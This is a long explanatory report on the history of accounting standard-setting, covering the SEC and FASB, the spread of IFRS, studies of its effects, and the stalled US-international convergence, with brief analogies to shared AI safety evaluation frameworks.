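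The SEC proposed a new method based on estimated reserves and let companies use either existing method in the meantime. In February 1979 FASB suspended its requirement, since it could hardly enforce a rule that the SEC had rejected. In 1981 the SEC gave up on replacing the existing methods with its own, largely because the estimates were too uncertain. Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules for financial statements, still lets a listed producer choose between successful efforts and full cost.

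The independents' case made some sense, because exploration companies expect to drill dry wells and can count them as part of the cost of the successful ones. But the two methods do not correspond to different kinds of drilling, and identical companies can choose different methods. This is quite close to the third sign of entrenchment, in which differences persist even though people recognize a better alternative, except that the parties never agreed which method was better.

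### What the law of 2002 added

Until 2002, FASB's recognition rested on the SEC's own policy, and its parent foundation relied partly on voluntary contributions from the companies and audit firms that had to work under FASB's standards. Because the board knew who its donors were, they could influence it without making threats.

Congress changed both arrangements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Under the act, the SEC may recognize a private body's standards as generally accepted if the body meets certain conditions, including considering the need to keep its standards current. The SEC confirmed FASB's status on those terms in 2003, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), a review by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. The act also made listed companies pay an annual fee to support the standard setter, in proportion to their market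 value, whether or not they agree with its standards.

The history of employee stock options suggests, but can't prove, that the new funding helped FASB resist pressure. In the mid-1990s FASB tried to make companies count options as an expense, but settled for requiring disclosure under heavy pressure from companies and the Senate. In 2004 it required the expense despite renewed opposition in Congress. The Enron scandal had also made it much harder to argue publicly for more flattering accounts, so the new funding explains only part of the change.

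### Which differences survived

FASB and the SEC removed many differences in how companies kept their accounts. After 1965, stores could no longer choose how to label deferred tax on installment sales. A 1974 FASB standard has generally required American companies to charge research and development costs against profit as they spend the money. Some had previously spread these costs over later years. In 2001 FASB abolished "pooling", a way of combining two companies' accounts after a merger without recording the full price paid. It overcame opposition partly by dropping its requirement for an annual charge on goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets.

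Opposition often faded once a rule was in force. FASB (1985), reviewing its own standards, wrote that in most cases users, companies and auditors had generally stopped repeating the criticisms they had made beforehand. FASB had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it fits the idea that much of the burden of a common standard comes during the switch.

Companies still have other choices. They can use straight-line depreciation or methods that charge more in the early years, so May's first example of diversity partly remains. They can also use flow-through or deferral for an investment tax credit, either of the two oil and gas methods, and any of several ways of calculating the cost of unsold goods. These choices cause less trouble than in 1932, mainly because they are exceptions within a long common rulebook and companies have to disclose much more about them.

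Each of the four surviving differences has its own history, and four cases are too few to support a general rule. But in the two best-documented failures to require a single method, the companies that wanted to keep a choice had allies in government with concerns other than comparable accounts. The government's interest in investment helped businesses defending flow-through, and federal departments worried about competition supported the independent oil producers.

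Tax law protects one of the methods of valuing unsold goods. Under "last in, first out", a company assumes that it sells its newest stock first, which lowers its taxable profit when prices are rising. Since the late 1930s, a company that uses this method for tax has generally had to use it in its published accounts too. If FASB abolished the method while that rule stood, companies using it could face large tax bills, so they have good reason to defend it whether or not it is good accounting.

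## Why did international accounting standards spread, and did they make accounts comparable?

In 1973, the year FASB began work, accountants' organizations from nine countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee to write basic standards and promote them worldwide. No regulator would reject accounts that broke the committee's standards, as the SEC would for FASB's, so the committee needed standards that accountants in very different countries would accept willingly.

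### Agreement first, uniformity later

The easiest way to get agreement was to allow what the member countries already did. The committee had issued 25 standards by 1987. According to FASB's *Comparability in International Accounting Standards*, these mostly distilled existing practice around the world and often allowed several treatments of the same transaction.

Suppose a shop buys a chair for $100, later buys an identical one for $140, and sells one of them for $200. It reports a profit of $100 if it assumes it sold the older chair, $60 if it assumes it sold the newer one, and $80 if it uses the average cost. The committee's early standard on unsold goods permitted all three methods.

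Countries could accept a standard that offered options without changing much, so investors gained little from it. Few countries used the committee's standards before 2002, and many of those that did had no standard-setting system of their own. The options probably still helped, because they kept accountants from the member countries working together long enough to attempt stricter standards.

In 1987 the committee began a project to reduce the number of permitted alternatives, and it published its proposals in 1989. Removing options was much harder, because companies somewhere had to give up a familiar method each time. The committee tried to abolish "last in, first out", the method that gives the shop a $60 profit, but could not get enough votes. Its successor banned the method in 2003, while American rules still allow it.

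### A deal with the securities regulators

The committee also needed to give companies a reason to use its standards. A company that wanted to sell shares abroad often had to restate its results under the foreign country's rules, which was expensive. Securities regulators could remove that expense by accepting accounts prepared under the international standards.

In 1995 the committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of regulators that includes the SEC, agreed on a list of core standards that the committee would complete by 1999. If IOSCO found the completed standards acceptable, it would recommend that regulators in all capital markets let foreign companies use them. The agreement gave regulators some influence over the quality of the standards and gave the committee a chance of seeing them used.

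The SEC set its own conditions in 1996. The standards had to be comprehensive enough and of high quality, and companies and auditors had to interpret and apply them rigorously. In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the G7 finance ministers called for the standards to be completed quickly.

IOSCO endorsed the core standards in 2000. The SEC played a leading role in that decision and in the redesign of the committee, according to a staff paper by the IFRS Foundation (2012), which now oversees the IASB. But IOSCO's recommendations did not bind its members, and the SEC kept requiring foreign companies to reconcile their profit and equity to US GAAP until 2007.

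The IASB replaced the committee in 2001. It had 14 members from nine countries, and trustees appointed and oversaw them, much as in FASB's system. The new board could write stricter standards than a committee of national accounting bodies, but it still could not make anyone use them.

### Europe sets a date

The European Union solved much of this problem in 2002. It passed a regulation that required listed companies to use IFRS from 2005 in their consolidated accounts, which present a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single business. The EU was the first major capital market to require IFRS.

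The regulation removed most of the uncertainty that kept the four companies in the earlier example waiting for one another. A French company knew that its German and Italian competitors had to switch by the same date, and it had more than two years to prepare. Accountants, software suppliers and universities could plan for the change too.

The regulation's limited scope also made switching easier. It applied to the accounts of listed groups and let each member state decide whether to permit or require IFRS in the separate accounts of individual companies within a group. Some states still prohibit this. Separate accounts often affect a company's taxes and the dividends it can legally pay, so requiring IFRS for them too would have drawn many more laws and officials into the dispute.

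The regulation required member states to take appropriate measures to ensure compliance, but it did not create a European body to check accounts. States met this requirement in different ways and at different times. Researchers later used these differences to separate the effects of the standards from those of enforcement.

### Endorsement and the dispute over IAS 39

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the standards, but public authorities in the EU review each new one before it becomes binding in European law. This process, called endorsement, gives elected governments some control over the rules. It also lets companies that failed to persuade the IASB make their case again.

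The best-known dispute concerned IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. The European Commission endorsed most of it in 2004 but left out two parts. Eccles and Soonawalla (2022) write in *The Complex, Contentious, and Changing Nature of Financial Reporting Standards* that these carve-outs concerned fair value and hedge accounting.

Fair value is roughly what an asset or debt would fetch on the market today. IAS 39 let companies choose to record their own debts at fair value. If a bank owes $100 million on its bonds and investors begin to doubt that it will repay, the market value of the bonds might drop to $90 million. The bank could then report a $10 million gain, even though it still owed the full $100 million. This has some logic, since the bank could in principle buy the bonds back for $90 million, but it would be reporting a profit because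 its finances looked worse. The IASB narrowed the option in 2005, and the Commission then dropped that carve-out.

The hedging carve-out has lasted much longer. Banks often lend at fixed interest rates for many years and fund the loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Most of this money stays in the bank, so banks treat it as long-term funding and use derivatives to manage the remaining interest rate risk. IAS 39 required them to record the derivatives at fair value but did not let them treat such deposits as the item being hedged. A bank that had reduced its risk could therefore report more volatile profits. The Commission gave European banks the exemption they wanted from this rule.

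The IASB still has not settled this general problem. The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists among the year's main achievements a proposed new model for how financial institutions report interest rate risk. The banks therefore seem to have identified a real weakness in the standard, even though they also stood to gain from smoother profits. A ban on carve-outs would have pressured European governments to choose between a flawed rule and no common rules.

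Large international companies had a reason to stay close to the original text of IFRS. When the SEC stopped requiring reconciliations in 2007, the change covered only foreign companies that used IFRS as issued by the IASB, so a company that relied on a local exception did not qualify. IAS Plus' *41 additional jurisdiction profiles added on the use of IFRS* (2013) reported that the IFRS Foundation described local modifications as rare and mostly temporary, although the foundation had an interest in saying so.

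### Why other countries followed

More than 50 countries, including the EU's members, made IFRS compulsory for all listed companies between 2003 and 2008. This is surprising if accounting rules have to fit a country's courts, auditors and regulators, because those institutions rarely changed much when countries adopted IFRS. Ramanna and Sletten's *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* (2013) tested whether countries were following their trading partners.

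Ramanna and Sletten classified 92 jurisdictions in each of those years, counting the EU as one. A jurisdiction scored 1 if it had done nothing about IFRS, 2 if it had taken partial steps, such as allowing companies to choose IFRS, and 3 if it required IFRS for all listed companies. They then estimated each country's trade with full adopters as a share of its economy. They used trade figures from three years earlier because governments typically decided about two years before the rules took effect, so later figures might already reflect the decision.

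Countries that traded more with IFRS adopters moved further toward IFRS. For a country of average size, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trade with adopters raised the score by 0.25, a quarter of the gap between doing nothing and taking partial steps. The increase was 0.46 for the smallest quarter of countries and 0.05 for the largest quarter. After Ramanna and Sletten controlled for other explanations, such as pressure from the World Bank, the arrival of big audit firms and general globalization, the effect fell to 0.15 for a country of average size and 0.36 for the smallest quarter.

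The difference between large and small countries makes sense, because foreign investors will learn the accounting rules of an economy too large to ignore but may not bother for a small one. Ramanna and Sletten quote the head of Ghana's accountancy body, who said in 2006 that Ghana had to "join the bandwagon". Their earlier study of 102 countries outside the EU, *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?*, found that more powerful countries were less likely to adopt the standards, perhaps because they were less willing to give up control of their own rules. The United States fits this pattern, since it still requires its own companies to use US GAAP.

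The evidence for network effects is reasonably good but depends partly on the method. The effect was smaller with a simpler measure of trade, and it disappeared in some of the alternative statistical models. Data on investment between countries were too scarce to use, although investors are the main readers of accounts. The results also weakened when Ramanna and Sletten left out trade with the EU, and in one version they became statistically insignificant. The EU, a very large market, committed first and gave its smaller trading partners a reason to follow, so the evidence doesn't show that just any early group of adopters can start a worldwide movement.

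The study measured the benefits countries could expect, so it could not show whether they received them. Ramanna and Sletten point out that a country may adopt IFRS even when its own standards suit its institutions better.

### How far IFRS has spread

By March 2026 more than 140 jurisdictions required companies to use IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's annual report. Most had done so before 2018. The foundation counted 101 of 122 jurisdictions in 2013, and its *Analysis of the IFRS jurisdiction profiles* (2018) counted 144 of 166 in April 2018. Part of that increase came from examining more jurisdictions. *International financial reporting standards as the basis of financial reporting* (Stanković and Dimitrijević, 2025) reports 147 of 168, using data from February 2024.

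These totals cover banks and other companies with public responsibilities as well as listed companies, and 14 of the 168 jurisdictions had no financial market. Stanković and Dimitrijević found that 135 jurisdictions required IFRS specifically for listed companies. The totals also give a small island the same weight as Germany, and they count a country as an adopter whether or not anyone there checks the accounts.

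### What happened when companies switched

Researchers can't directly observe how useful a company's accounts are, so many have looked at the stock market. When investors learn more from a company's accounts, they have less reason to worry that the person on the other side of a trade knows something they don't. Dealers can then narrow the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell a share. Economists call a share liquid if people can trade it quickly and cheaply.

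*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) studied more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS, comparing them from 2001 to 2005 with companies that were not yet using it. The switch coincided with a fall of 0.12 percentage points in bid-ask spreads, an improvement of about 6% on the earlier median. The share of days without trades in a company's stock fell by one percentage point, an improvement of about 4%.

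The results for the cost of capital, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, were less clear. Daske and colleagues found that it rose in the year of the switch, but fell by 0.26 percentage points when they measured the effect in the year before the switch. The earlier measurement assumes that investors anticipated the change, which is reasonable but uncertain.

The gains appeared only in countries with relatively strict enforcement and in those where companies had strong incentives to be open. Companies that had chosen IFRS before it became compulsory also gained when the requirement arrived, generally more than the companies that had to switch. Their own rules had hardly changed, so something else must have helped them. Daske and colleagues tested whether their accounts had become more useful because competitors now used the same rules, but found no statistical support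 for this. They thought it likely that new enforcement, introduced at about the same time, explained part of the improvement.

Two of them later examined this possibility with another colleague. For *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) asked regulators, audit experts and academics when 56 countries had made substantial changes to how they enforced accounting rules. Examples included setting up a new supervisory agency, or starting to review accounts without waiting for a complaint. They then compared quarterly changes in liquidity from 2001 to 2009 across countries that had changed their standards, their enforcement, or both:

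| What changed | Where | Did liquidity improve? |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS and enforcement together | Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | Yes, by 18–23% |
| IFRS without a major enforcement change | Other EU countries, and adopters outside the EU | Little evidence of it |
| Enforcement, after an earlier move to IFRS | Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey and others | Yes |
| Enforcement without IFRS | Japan | Yes |

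In the five European countries, the improvement lowered trading costs by between $110,000 and $290,000 a year for the median company. Countries that had strong legal systems but did not change their enforcement saw little or no gain from IFRS. Shares also became more liquid in Japan, which tightened enforcement in 2005 without requiring IFRS. Companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily gained only in the countries that changed their enforcement, so the comparability of companies' accounts probably does not explain much of the earlier result.

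This is strong evidence that the change of standards was not the main cause of the improvement in liquidity. The evidence that enforcement was the main cause is weaker, because countries that tightened enforcement may also have changed related rules, such as those for auditors. Christensen and colleagues also could not rule out that enforcement works only if the standards are good. Japan shows that IFRS was not necessary, but it already had its own detailed rules, and without them its regulators would have had much less to enforce.

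### The same rules in different hands

IFRS leaves a lot to companies' judgment, and some companies changed little when they adopted it. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) divided adopters into "serious" and "label" groups based on changes in each company's incentives, its actual reporting and the scrutiny it faced. Serious adopters had more liquid shares and a lower cost of capital after the switch, while label adopters did not. Serious adopters may have made other changes at the same time to win investors' trust, so the standards themselves may not have caused these improvements.

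Where IFRS left a choice open, companies also tended to keep the method that had been usual in their country before IFRS. The accounting researchers Erlend Kvaal and Christopher Nobes found this in 2010 when they examined 16 such choices in the annual reports of the largest listed companies in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Under IFRS, the shop in the earlier example can no longer report a profit of $60, but it can still report $80 or $100, and which figure it reports may well depend on where its accountants trained.

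These habits are a fairly mild form of entrenchment. Companies usually disclose the method they use, and many of the 16 choices affected how a company laid out its accounts more than the profit it reported. But the habits suggest that an option will rarely disappear just because companies follow the same standards. If the IASB wants companies to use one method, it generally has to remove the others.

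Companies' incentives can undermine good standards even where those standards allow few options. Ray Ball, Ashok Robin and Joanna Shuang Wu showed this in a 2003 study of Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose standards drew on British, American and international models that experts generally regarded as high in quality. They looked at how quickly companies' reported profits reflected bad news, since managers usually have more reason to delay reporting losses than gains. Reporting was no better than in countries whose standards had a poorer reputation. Many of the companies were family-owned and dealt privately with their banks, so few outsiders demanded prompt public disclosure of losses.

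Outright violations were also common in some places. Stanković and Dimitrijević cite a 2003 study by Martin Glaum and Donna Street that found significant non-compliance among German companies, especially those using international standards rather than US GAAP. Stanković and Dimitrijević argue that widespread formal adoption still hides weak supervision and uneven application, particularly in poorer countries. Their count of legal requirements can't test this claim, but the earlier studies make it plausible.

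### How much did the common text achieve?

Some research is more favorable to the standards. In 2012 Mary Barth, Wayne Landsman and colleagues matched companies that had adopted IFRS with similar American companies and tested whether the same accounting figures corresponded to similar share prices and returns. The adopters' figures were more comparable with American ones under IFRS than under national rules, although differences remained. The improvement was generally greater in countries with strong enforcement.

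This does not necessarily contradict Christensen and colleagues, who measured how easily investors could trade shares. Common standards can make two companies' profit figures more alike without making their shares much cheaper to trade. Analysts may already have known how to adjust for the old differences, or they may still distrust the new figures.

The studies disagree more directly about the role of existing institutions. Daske and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the benefits appeared where enforcement was already strong. Christensen and colleagues found that a strong legal system was not enough and that the benefits followed a change in enforcement. The later study can better separate the two explanations because it covered more countries and a longer period, used quarterly data, and recorded when enforcement changed.

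The IFRS Foundation still lists cheaper capital among the benefits of its standards. Leuz (2015) objected to such claims because policymakers need to know whether the standards themselves caused the improvement, and he and his colleagues had found no effect from IFRS alone. Figures in a presentation by the IFRS Foundation (2026) suggest that the benefit depends on a company's size. In Switzerland, where listed companies can choose between IFRS and simpler local rules, companies worth less than 4 billion francs attracted about the same number of analysts under either system. Companies worth 4 to 6 billion averaged 6.3 analysts under one system, presumably IFRS, and 5.5 under the other. Companies that choose IFRS probably differ in other ways too, but a small company with mostly local investors may be right to think that an international standard offers it little.

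Shared standards probably made accounts somewhat more comparable, but they helped investors much less than supporters had hoped unless someone also checked how companies applied them. The same problem could easily arise with AI safety, since companies with identical thresholds can still test their models very differently. Shared standards could even make those differences harder to see, because a careful company and a careless one would describe their results in the same words. A shared evaluation protocol would therefore help much more if someone outside the company had the power to repeat the test.

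## Why did convergence between American and international accounting rules stall?

While other countries replaced their own rules with IFRS, the United States kept US GAAP, and FASB and the IASB set out to remove the differences between the two rulebooks. Over about twelve years of joint work, the boards agreed on revenue, partly agreed on leases, and ended up with separate rules for loan losses and insurance. Meanwhile the SEC considered making American companies use IFRS but never reached a decision.

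### From Norwalk to the 2012 report

FASB and the IASB met at FASB's offices in Norwalk, Connecticut, on September 18, 2002, two months after the EU passed its IFRS regulation. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), they promised to use their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible" and to coordinate future work to keep them that way. They set no final date, and each board kept its own rulebook. Former IASB member Paul Pacter explained in Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013) that people generally took "fully compatible" to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS.

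If one board clearly had the better rule, the other would adopt it. But on many large topics neither board liked its own rule. In February 2006 they decided to write new common standards on those topics, because removing the differences between two weak standards was a poor use of their time. FASB and IASB's *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006) lists eleven such topics, including revenue, leases and financial instruments.

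The boards also hoped that the SEC would drop its reconciliation requirement for foreign companies by 2009, which depended partly on "measurable progress" in their joint work. The goals for 2008 were fairly modest. The boards aimed to publish at least one consultation document on revenue and to decide whether to start a project on leases.

The SEC dropped the requirement in November 2007, before those goals came due. It received about 125 letters on the proposal, and some investors and analysts warned that the change would slow or even halt convergence. The commission replied in *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) that capital markets would maintain the incentive for common standards, whether or not companies had to reconcile. FASB wanted to go further, and together with its parent foundation it told the SEC that American companies should move to an improved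 version of IFRS.

A year later the SEC proposed a timetable for this, under which it would decide in 2011 whether to require IFRS from 2014, according to the law firm Cahill's *SEC Publishes Roadmap For Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008). Christopher Cox, the chairman behind the plan, left soon afterwards. Emre Carr, who worked on the question as an SEC economist, told the magazine CFO that the next chairman, Mary Schapiro, was less optimistic about it. Carr and other staff members devised a compromise called "condorsement". FASB would keep converging its rules with IFRS for five to seven years, then decide whether to endorse each new international standard for American use. By Carr's account, the SEC wanted to offer supporters of IFRS something without making a firm commitment.

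The SEC's staff published their final report on July 13, 2012, after the SEC had already missed its 2011 date for a decision. The 127-page report contained no recommendation.

### What the SEC staff found

The staff had only mild complaints about the international standards themselves. They reported that people in finance generally thought IFRS was high quality, though it had gaps in areas such as insurance, mining and regulated utilities. The staff were more worried about the cost of switching and about who would control the rules afterwards.

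Many companies told SEC staff that full adoption could be among the largest accounting costs they had ever faced, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC report offers detailed look at IFRS* (2012). About 10,000 companies filed reports with the SEC, and most of their employees knew little or nothing about IFRS. A multinational could save money by using one set of rules for all its subsidiaries, but a company that operated only in the United States would pay for the change and get little benefit. Unlike the earlier four-company example, in which everyone gained equally from a joint move, a switch to IFRS would have lowered costs for a few large companies and raised them for thousands of smaller ones. Even a well-coordinated switch would therefore have left many of the smaller companies worse off.

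The IFRS Foundation replied in October 2012 with cost figures from countries that had already switched. In a Canadian study of 146 companies, two-thirds had budgeted less than 500,000 Canadian dollars. The estimate in South Korea was $250,000 for a non-financial company and $2.4 million for a financial one. Although the foundation wanted the United States to join, and planned spending in Canada is only a rough guide to American costs, these figures make it unlikely that expense alone was prohibitive for large companies.

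Control over the rules seems to have mattered more. Minke-Girard (2012), an SEC accountant, said in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* that the vast majority of participants in American markets opposed giving the IASB's standards direct authority. They were more open to having FASB review each standard first. The EU already did much the same through endorsement, so a wish for national control did not rule out IFRS. But the United States would have given up more than most countries, because it already had an influential board of its own.

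The staff also worried about who paid for the IASB. About a quarter of its 2012 funding was due to come from seven of the largest accounting firms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012), and the IFRS Foundation could not compel anyone to contribute. Congress had removed this weakness from FASB's funding in 2002. American reluctance was part of the problem. The IFRS Foundation calculated the American share for 2012 at about £4.3 million, based on the size of the economy, but expected to collect £1.3 million. Americans held between a fifth and a quarter of the seats on the foundation's bodies. The SEC said it could not raise money for a private organization and might need an appropriation from Congress to pay the foundation directly.

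SEC staff found that most of the IFRS accounts they examined appeared to comply with the standards, but that companies applied the standards in different ways. This inconsistency reduced the benefit American investors could expect from common rules. It was a weaker argument against adopting IFRS itself, because the SEC would still have enforced the rules for companies listed in the United States.

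The last obstacle, and the second sign of entrenchment, was that many laws, regulations and private contracts refer to US GAAP. For example, a loan agreement might require a company to keep its debt below three times its profit, as measured under US GAAP. If the rules changed, the company could break the agreement without any change in its business. Federal contracting rules also draw on US GAAP, and the IFRS ban on "last in, first out" inventory accounting would have raised some companies' taxes.

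Other countries had avoided part of this problem fairly easily. According to the IFRS Foundation, many kept the references to national rules in their laws and declared that IFRS counted as those rules. FASB could have done something similar by copying the international standards into US GAAP, and industry regulators told the SEC that this would ease many of their concerns. It would have preserved the wording of the contracts, but not the profit figures the parties had in mind when they signed.

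### Four joint projects

These obstacles help explain why the United States did not adopt IFRS, but they explain less well why the two boards failed to write the same new standards. The boards could have issued identical rules under separate names, which would have left every reference to US GAAP in place. They came close to this in one of four major attempts.

| Project | Did both boards want new rules? | Who lobbied | What differed at the end |
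|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes | Telephone companies and contractors in several countries | Mostly details |
| Leases | Yes | Property and leasing companies, especially American ones | When the cost of many leases reduces profit |
| Credit losses | Yes | Banks, investors and bank regulators, with different demands in different markets | How much expected loss a bank records at the start |
| Insurance | Only the IASB needed a full new standard | Insurers, including American ones that preferred their existing rules | Most of the method |

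American companies had more than 200 pieces of guidance on when to record revenue from a sale, many of them for particular industries. IFRS had only two short standards, which gave little help with complicated contracts. Both boards therefore had a good reason to start again.

Telephone companies were among the strongest critics of the new standard. Suppose a customer pays $1,200 for a two-year service plan and gets a "free" phone. Sold separately, the plan would cost $1,200 and the phone $600. Under the new standard, the company splits the $1,200 payment in proportion to those prices, so it records $400 in revenue as soon as it hands over the phone. American and European companies made much the same complaint about having to do this for millions of contracts, so their lobbying did not lead the boards to adopt different rules.

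The American and international boards issued the revenue standard together in May 2014, with largely identical text. One remaining difference is the meaning of "probable". A company can apply the standard to a contract only if it is probable that the customer will pay, which means more likely than not under IFRS and a considerably higher likelihood under US GAAP. A contract with a customer who has a 60% chance of paying would pass the IFRS test but probably fail the US GAAP test.

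Under the old lease rules, an airline could rent its planes for years without showing the future payments as debt. Both boards agreed to end this by requiring companies to put almost all leases longer than twelve months on the balance sheet, but they disagreed about how those leases should affect reported profit. The IASB decided to treat every such lease like a purchase made with borrowed money, while FASB kept a second method for leases that look more like ordinary rent.

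For a three-year lease at 100 a year with an interest rate of 10%, a company using FASB's rent-like method reports a cost of 100 each year. Under the IASB's method, it reports about 108, then 100, then 92, because interest is highest when the debt is largest. The total is 300 either way. American property and leasing groups had warned that the new rules would damage their industries, and FASB's choice spared many companies a change in the timing of their costs. FASB also had a reasonable argument for its method, since a tenant who rents an office for three years gets about the same use from it each year.

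For insurance, the IASB had only a temporary standard, issued in 2004, which let insurers keep most of their national methods. FASB had detailed rules that many American insurers were content with, and insurance was not among the eleven topics of 2006. After American insurers and others strongly opposed a complete replacement, FASB decided in 2014 to make limited improvements to its own rules. The IASB finished its standard alone in 2017, but the EU gave insurers an exemption from one of its requirements, so the IASB did not get full uniformity even among its own users.

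### One loan, two provisions

Banks set aside a provision, an amount charged against profit, for loans that customers may not repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, both rulebooks generally made banks wait for evidence that a loss had already occurred before doing so. Critics thought this had let banks report healthy profits for too long, and G20 leaders pressed the boards for a better method. The boards agreed that banks should also record losses they expected.

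Suppose a bank lends 1,000 and expects to lose 1% of the loan from defaults in the next twelve months and 4% from defaults over the loan's whole life. Under IFRS, the first provision is 10, because the bank initially counts only losses from defaults it expects within a year. Under US GAAP, it is 40, because the bank counts all expected lifetime losses immediately. A bank with $10 billion of such loans would initially report $300 million less profit under US GAAP.

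Now suppose a year later the borrower is in serious trouble, and the expected loss over the rest of the loan has risen to 100. IFRS also requires a provision for expected losses over the whole life of the loan once the risk has risen significantly, so both banks now need a provision of 100. The bank using IFRS takes a further charge of 90, while the American bank takes 60. The choice of rules affects when a bank records the expected loss, but not how much money it eventually loses.

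Each board had a serious argument. A bank charges risky borrowers more interest to cover the losses it expects, and it earns that interest over several years. If it records the whole expected loss on the first day, a sound loan appears to lose money at first. The IASB's method mostly avoids this, but its twelve-month limit is a compromise with no deep principle behind it, and a bank can delay reporting losses by denying that the risk has risen "significantly". FASB's method is simpler and gives investors a fuller warning of losses.

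The boards worked on a shared model until the summer of 2012, when FASB moved away from it after Americans complained that it was hard to understand and apply. Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chairman, said it was "deeply embarrassing" that the boards had no acceptable solution after three years, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The IASB issued its standard in 2014, and FASB issued its own in 2016.

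Under the old rules, the first provision on this loan would have been roughly zero in both systems. The boards tried to write a common rule and instead created a gap of 30. The two systems also diverged on leases, after treating the yearly cost of renting in much the same way under the old rules. The 2006 plan to replace weak standards rather than adjust them probably produced better accounting, but it meant a failed project could leave the two rulebooks further apart than before.

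### Lock-in, sovereignty, lobbying or disagreement?

Lock-in is a good explanation for the SEC's failure to move American companies to IFRS. Carr blamed the "huge switching cost" of changing accounting systems and contracts, and only large multinationals had much to gain. Lock-in also explains the insurance case reasonably well, because American insurers knew the existing rules and saw little reason to pay for new ones.

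Lock-in explains very little of the failure to converge on loan-loss rules. American banks had to replace their systems anyway, so a common new method would have cost them about as much as a separate one. For some companies, separate rules were more expensive. A partner at Ernst & Young told CFO that it was not uncommon for an American multinational to have 40 or 50 foreign subsidiaries reporting under IFRS, which would now need their own process for classifying financial instruments.

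Lobbying alone does not explain the stall, because every project attracted it, including the one that succeeded. It seems to have done the most damage when companies or investors in different places wanted different things. On revenue, a concession to the telephone companies would have pleased people on both sides of the Atlantic. On loan losses, FASB's American audience wanted something different from the IASB's much wider one. This pattern rests on only four projects, and the boards may also have disagreed more about loans because loans are harder to account for.

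These disagreements led to separate standards because nobody could overrule both boards, so each could keep the answer it preferred. As Hoogervorst told CFO, "two independent boards with different imperatives have a nasty habit of reaching different conclusions". Cox, by then out of office, blamed the IASB for being aloof and insensitive to American criticism. That may be true, but better relations would not have given anyone the authority to settle disagreements between the boards.

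The boards therefore probably split on loan losses because they honestly disagreed, and the split lasted because they had no way to break a tie. When FASB's members disagreed with one another, they voted, and American companies had to follow the result. Convergence required a majority on each board for every new standard and every later amendment. Pacter thought this made convergence unsustainable in the long term and that countries should adopt IFRS instead. He had sat on the IASB, so his view is not surprising, but the later history supports his claim that convergence was unsustainable.

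AI companies could face the same difficulty if they promise to align their frameworks but each keeps the final say over its own text. The frameworks might agree at first, then diverge as each company revises its tests.

### Did ending reconciliation remove the pressure?

The critics of 2007 argued, plausibly, that foreign companies had a reason to want IFRS to move closer to US GAAP because reconciliation cost them money. In their view, that reason would mostly disappear once the SEC accepted IFRS results without reconciliation.

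The timing does not fit this explanation very well. The boards kept working together for years and completed the revenue standard in 2014, more than six years after the decision to end reconciliation. The worst splits came from 2012 onward, as it became clear that the United States would not adopt IFRS soon. The prospect of American adoption had given both boards a new reason to cooperate, and its decline may have mattered more than the end of reconciliation. The IFRS Foundation warned in October 2012 that without an American decision, a decade of convergence might give way to a new period of divergence.

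The reconciliation requirement had also put pressure mainly on the IASB. American companies never had to reconcile their home accounts to IFRS, so the requirement gave FASB little reason to compromise. Yet it was FASB that left the shared model for loan losses and the joint insurance project. Keeping the requirement might have made the IASB more willing to accept American methods, but it seems unlikely to have kept FASB in those projects. On this evidence, the 2007 decision to drop the requirement weakened convergence somewhat but did not end it.

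Ending the reconciliations did remove a useful measurement. While foreign companies reconciled their results, anyone could see how much the same company's profit differed under the two sets of rules. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst who advises FASB, told Ho, in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*, that the reconciliations had been first-rate evidence of how close the results were. Without them, the boards could compare the texts of their rules but had much less data on the effects. Loan losses would be especially difficult for an outsider to convert today, because converting a provision of 10 under one set of rules to 40 under the other requires the bank's own forecasts.

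The reconciliations were an imperfect measure of how the two sets of rules differed, since some gaps came from old mergers or the companies' own choices. Many foreign companies also told the SEC in 2007 that analysts rarely asked about their reconciliations. But reconciliations can help the people who write the rules even if few investors read them. AI regulators may want to remember this if they start accepting one another's frameworks, since nobody would then have to run the same model through both sets of tests.

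### Atkins and the threat to bring it back

On September 10, 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told an OECD meeting in Paris that the SEC might need to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", because one of the premises of that decision might no longer hold. Atkins had voted for the decision as a commissioner.

Atkins complained more about money and priorities than about differences between the rulebooks. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation had announced a second board, for sustainability reporting, and he worried that it would draw resources and attention away from accounting. The foundation answered that it funds the two boards independently. Its revenue in 2024 was £67.6 million, 61% of it from contributions, according to Ho. FASB receives compulsory fees, but it faces political pressure too. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility*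 reported that Congress had threatened FASB's budget over new tax disclosure rules.

Some Americans would like the reconciliation requirement restored regardless of how the IASB is funded. Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB from 1987 to 1997, told Ho that convergence no longer seemed to be an imperative and that the SEC should seriously consider restoring it. But in December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, called for FASB and the IASB to resume converging their standards, the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA reported. He wanted to reduce cost and confusion for multinational companies, which is close to the goal the boards set in Norwalk in 2002.

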